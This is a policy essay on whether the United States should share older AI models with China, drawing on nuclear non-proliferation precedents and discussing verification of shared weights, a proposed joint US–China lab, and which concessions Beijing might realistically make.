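By the end of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons technology, but their original plan did not include help with civilian technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to renouncing them for nothing in return. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had reason to listen. The final treaty promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager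 see the Goldilocks effect here, since these countries were close enough to a bomb to be worth persuading but far enough away to accept. They acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango disagrees. He argues that Washington had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and that it shared technology with some that never joined the treaty.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. But Stafford and Trager cite three studies, published in 2009 and 2014, suggesting that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Some of those countries may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, so it is unclear how much the help contributed. One of the studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test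 in 1974, most suppliers began to make assistance conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and the prospect of assistance persuaded some countries to join. These conditions seem to have mattered, but an open release of an AI model would come without any.

The treaty is an imperfect guide to AI. Reactors and bombs are separate, and inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has enriched and to what level, but a general AI model uses the same weights for medicine and hacking. The nearest equivalent to a reactor would be a narrow model that is good at one peaceful task.

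The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated the treaty from the same side, seeking restraint from weaker countries, so it was not mainly a bargain between rivals. A closer precedent for helping a rival is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe this as unilateral sharing in the leader's own interest, since both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation. They add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A method for keeping an AI model under control might also be simple enough to share this way, though few models themselves are.

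### Is the shared model what the leader says it is?

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader could let its rival catch up at any time. If both countries promised to share their best models, neither could gain a decisive military advantage. But a country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one.

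Under a lagged transfer, the rival has agreed to take an inferior model, so the leader would have to cheat in some other way. It could deliver a weaker version than the one it sold in March, or claim that a model is one generation old while keeping two newer generations secret.

The rival could detect a weakened version fairly easily. If the March model was on public sale, the rival could have saved its answers to thousands of questions and compared them with answers from the delivered weights. The leader could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in March, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In December, the rival would check that its copy had the same fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had changed the file since March, but the file could still have contained hidden traps from the start.

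Testing the delivered file cannot rule out that a better model exists elsewhere. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a lag counted from public launch understates how far behind the recipient is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each slow down to avoid a shared disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its competitor responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

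How much secrecy matters depends on the bargain. In Stafford and Trager's, the laggard has already conceded the race, so a hidden advance does it little further harm. They also point out that the leader can keep a discovery secret only by not selling products based on it. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to stay level, and a single hidden model could prevent that.

They propose a joint laboratory, OpenSeek, formed by merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it so that it stayed the best in the world. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

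A joint laboratory makes cheating harder but not impossible. Each government would still have to trust that the other had no secret laboratory combining OpenSeek's discoveries with its own. Such a laboratory would need many chips and skilled people, which are harder to hide than a file. Because the United States has much more computing power, the equal split would be a far larger American concession than giving away any old model.

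The two countries would also have to agree on who gave up its programme first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that failed partly because of a similar dispute. The United States would have given up its bombs only once controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

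### Benefits, power and price

What the leader can ask for depends partly on whether it shares benefits or power. A medical model, or hosted access with strict limits, benefits the rival without much changing the balance of power. In return, the leader might reasonably ask for an incident report or a seat at safety talks. To persuade a rival to give up its frontier programme, the leader would probably have to share power, for example by offering the weights of its current models, large amounts of computing, or a say in how the leader uses its best models.

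A year-old American model gives a rival almost nothing while the rival is still building its own. If the rival stops, that model and its American successors eventually become the best the rival has, and the leader then controls something the rival badly needs.

A leader that gained an overwhelming advantage could break its promises without fear of punishment, and both governments know this. The rival would therefore want the models before it made concessions, while the leader would rather share one model at a time so that it could stop sharing. They could compromise by exchanging small concessions, with the rival pausing its programme but keeping its staff and data centres in case the leader broke its promises. The leader, however, could not take back any model weights it had shared.

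Offering a country a reward for slowing down may also give it a reason to speed up first. Stafford and Trager's Goldilocks cases create a similar incentive, because in them the leader shares only with a laggard that is close enough to threaten it. If the laggard's accidents would be harmful enough, however, the leader shares no matter how far behind the laggard is.

Another model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), suggests a more direct danger in sharing power. It examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A transfer large enough to close the gap could therefore lead a cautious laggard to deploy the technology.

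### The case for publishing without a deal

People who favour open release can reply that most of these difficulties come from trying to make a deal. A leader that publishes a model doesn't need a treaty or inspectors. The rival doesn't have to trust a private delivery, because outside researchers can check the file too.

Outsiders already inspect models in this way. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation which found that the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. The evaluators did not need Beijing's permission. If the United States published an older model, Chinese researchers could examine it on the same terms.

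Private tests by two governments would be more awkward, because the questions can be sensitive. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that neither country should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge it gives them in fields such as biology. With a published model, each government can run its most sensitive tests at home without revealing them to the other.

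The argument best answers the fear of a sabotaged or substituted model. It does not answer Goldstein and Salib's main concern, because publishing one model proves nothing about the models a country has kept. Publishing also gains the leader only goodwill. That may help between governments that have to keep negotiating, but the rival can accept the model and concede nothing.

### Which concessions are realistic?

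Concessions differ in how easily the leader could verify them and how willing Beijing would be to make them. The ratings below are judgements based on the talks so far.

| Concession by the rival | Can the leader check it? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Partly, when victims or security companies notice them | Under negotiation |
| Keep the weights of dangerous models off the internet | Yes, because anyone can see a release | Fairly good |
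| Keep people in control of nuclear weapons | Hardly at all | Agreed in 2024 without a transfer |
| Stop stealing American weights | Only when someone catches a theft | Easy to promise, hard to trust |
| Limit large training runs | Yes, with inspectors and chip counts | Poor for now |
| Give up small, secret research projects | No | Poor |

A leader can sometimes win a concession without giving up any technology. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials at the 2024 talks in Switzerland dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned the discussion to export controls. Later that year, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A leader would waste its older models by trading them for promises the rival would make anyway.

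The talks in 2024 also suggest that Beijing wants chips more than models. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wrote in May that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" because its priority is catching up, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026).

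Beijing may be more interested in models that help it defend itself. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, it left China out. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports a warning from the research firm IDC China that the exclusion could deepen a "generational gap" in AI defence. Beijing might therefore have made a concession in May in return for hosted access that let Chinese banks and power companies search their own software for flaws. That access becomes less valuable as Chinese laboratories build better models.

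Limits on training would be the most important concession, and the leader could verify some of them. In an interview about his Plan A, reported in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. He thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. Inspectors would miss smaller experiments, and might also miss work on making existing models more efficient. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests agreeing early not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines, which would be easier before anyone had built one there.

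A promise not to publish dangerous weights would be easier to enforce than any limit on research, because a breach would be public the same day. It also suits Beijing, which is already considering rules to keep its most sensitive models at home. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Bessent said after the Beijing summit in May that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models from non-state actors. The United States could hardly hold China to a promise not to publish while its own companies published models of the same kind, even old ones. Any lagged release would have to stay below the level of danger the two governments had agreed on.
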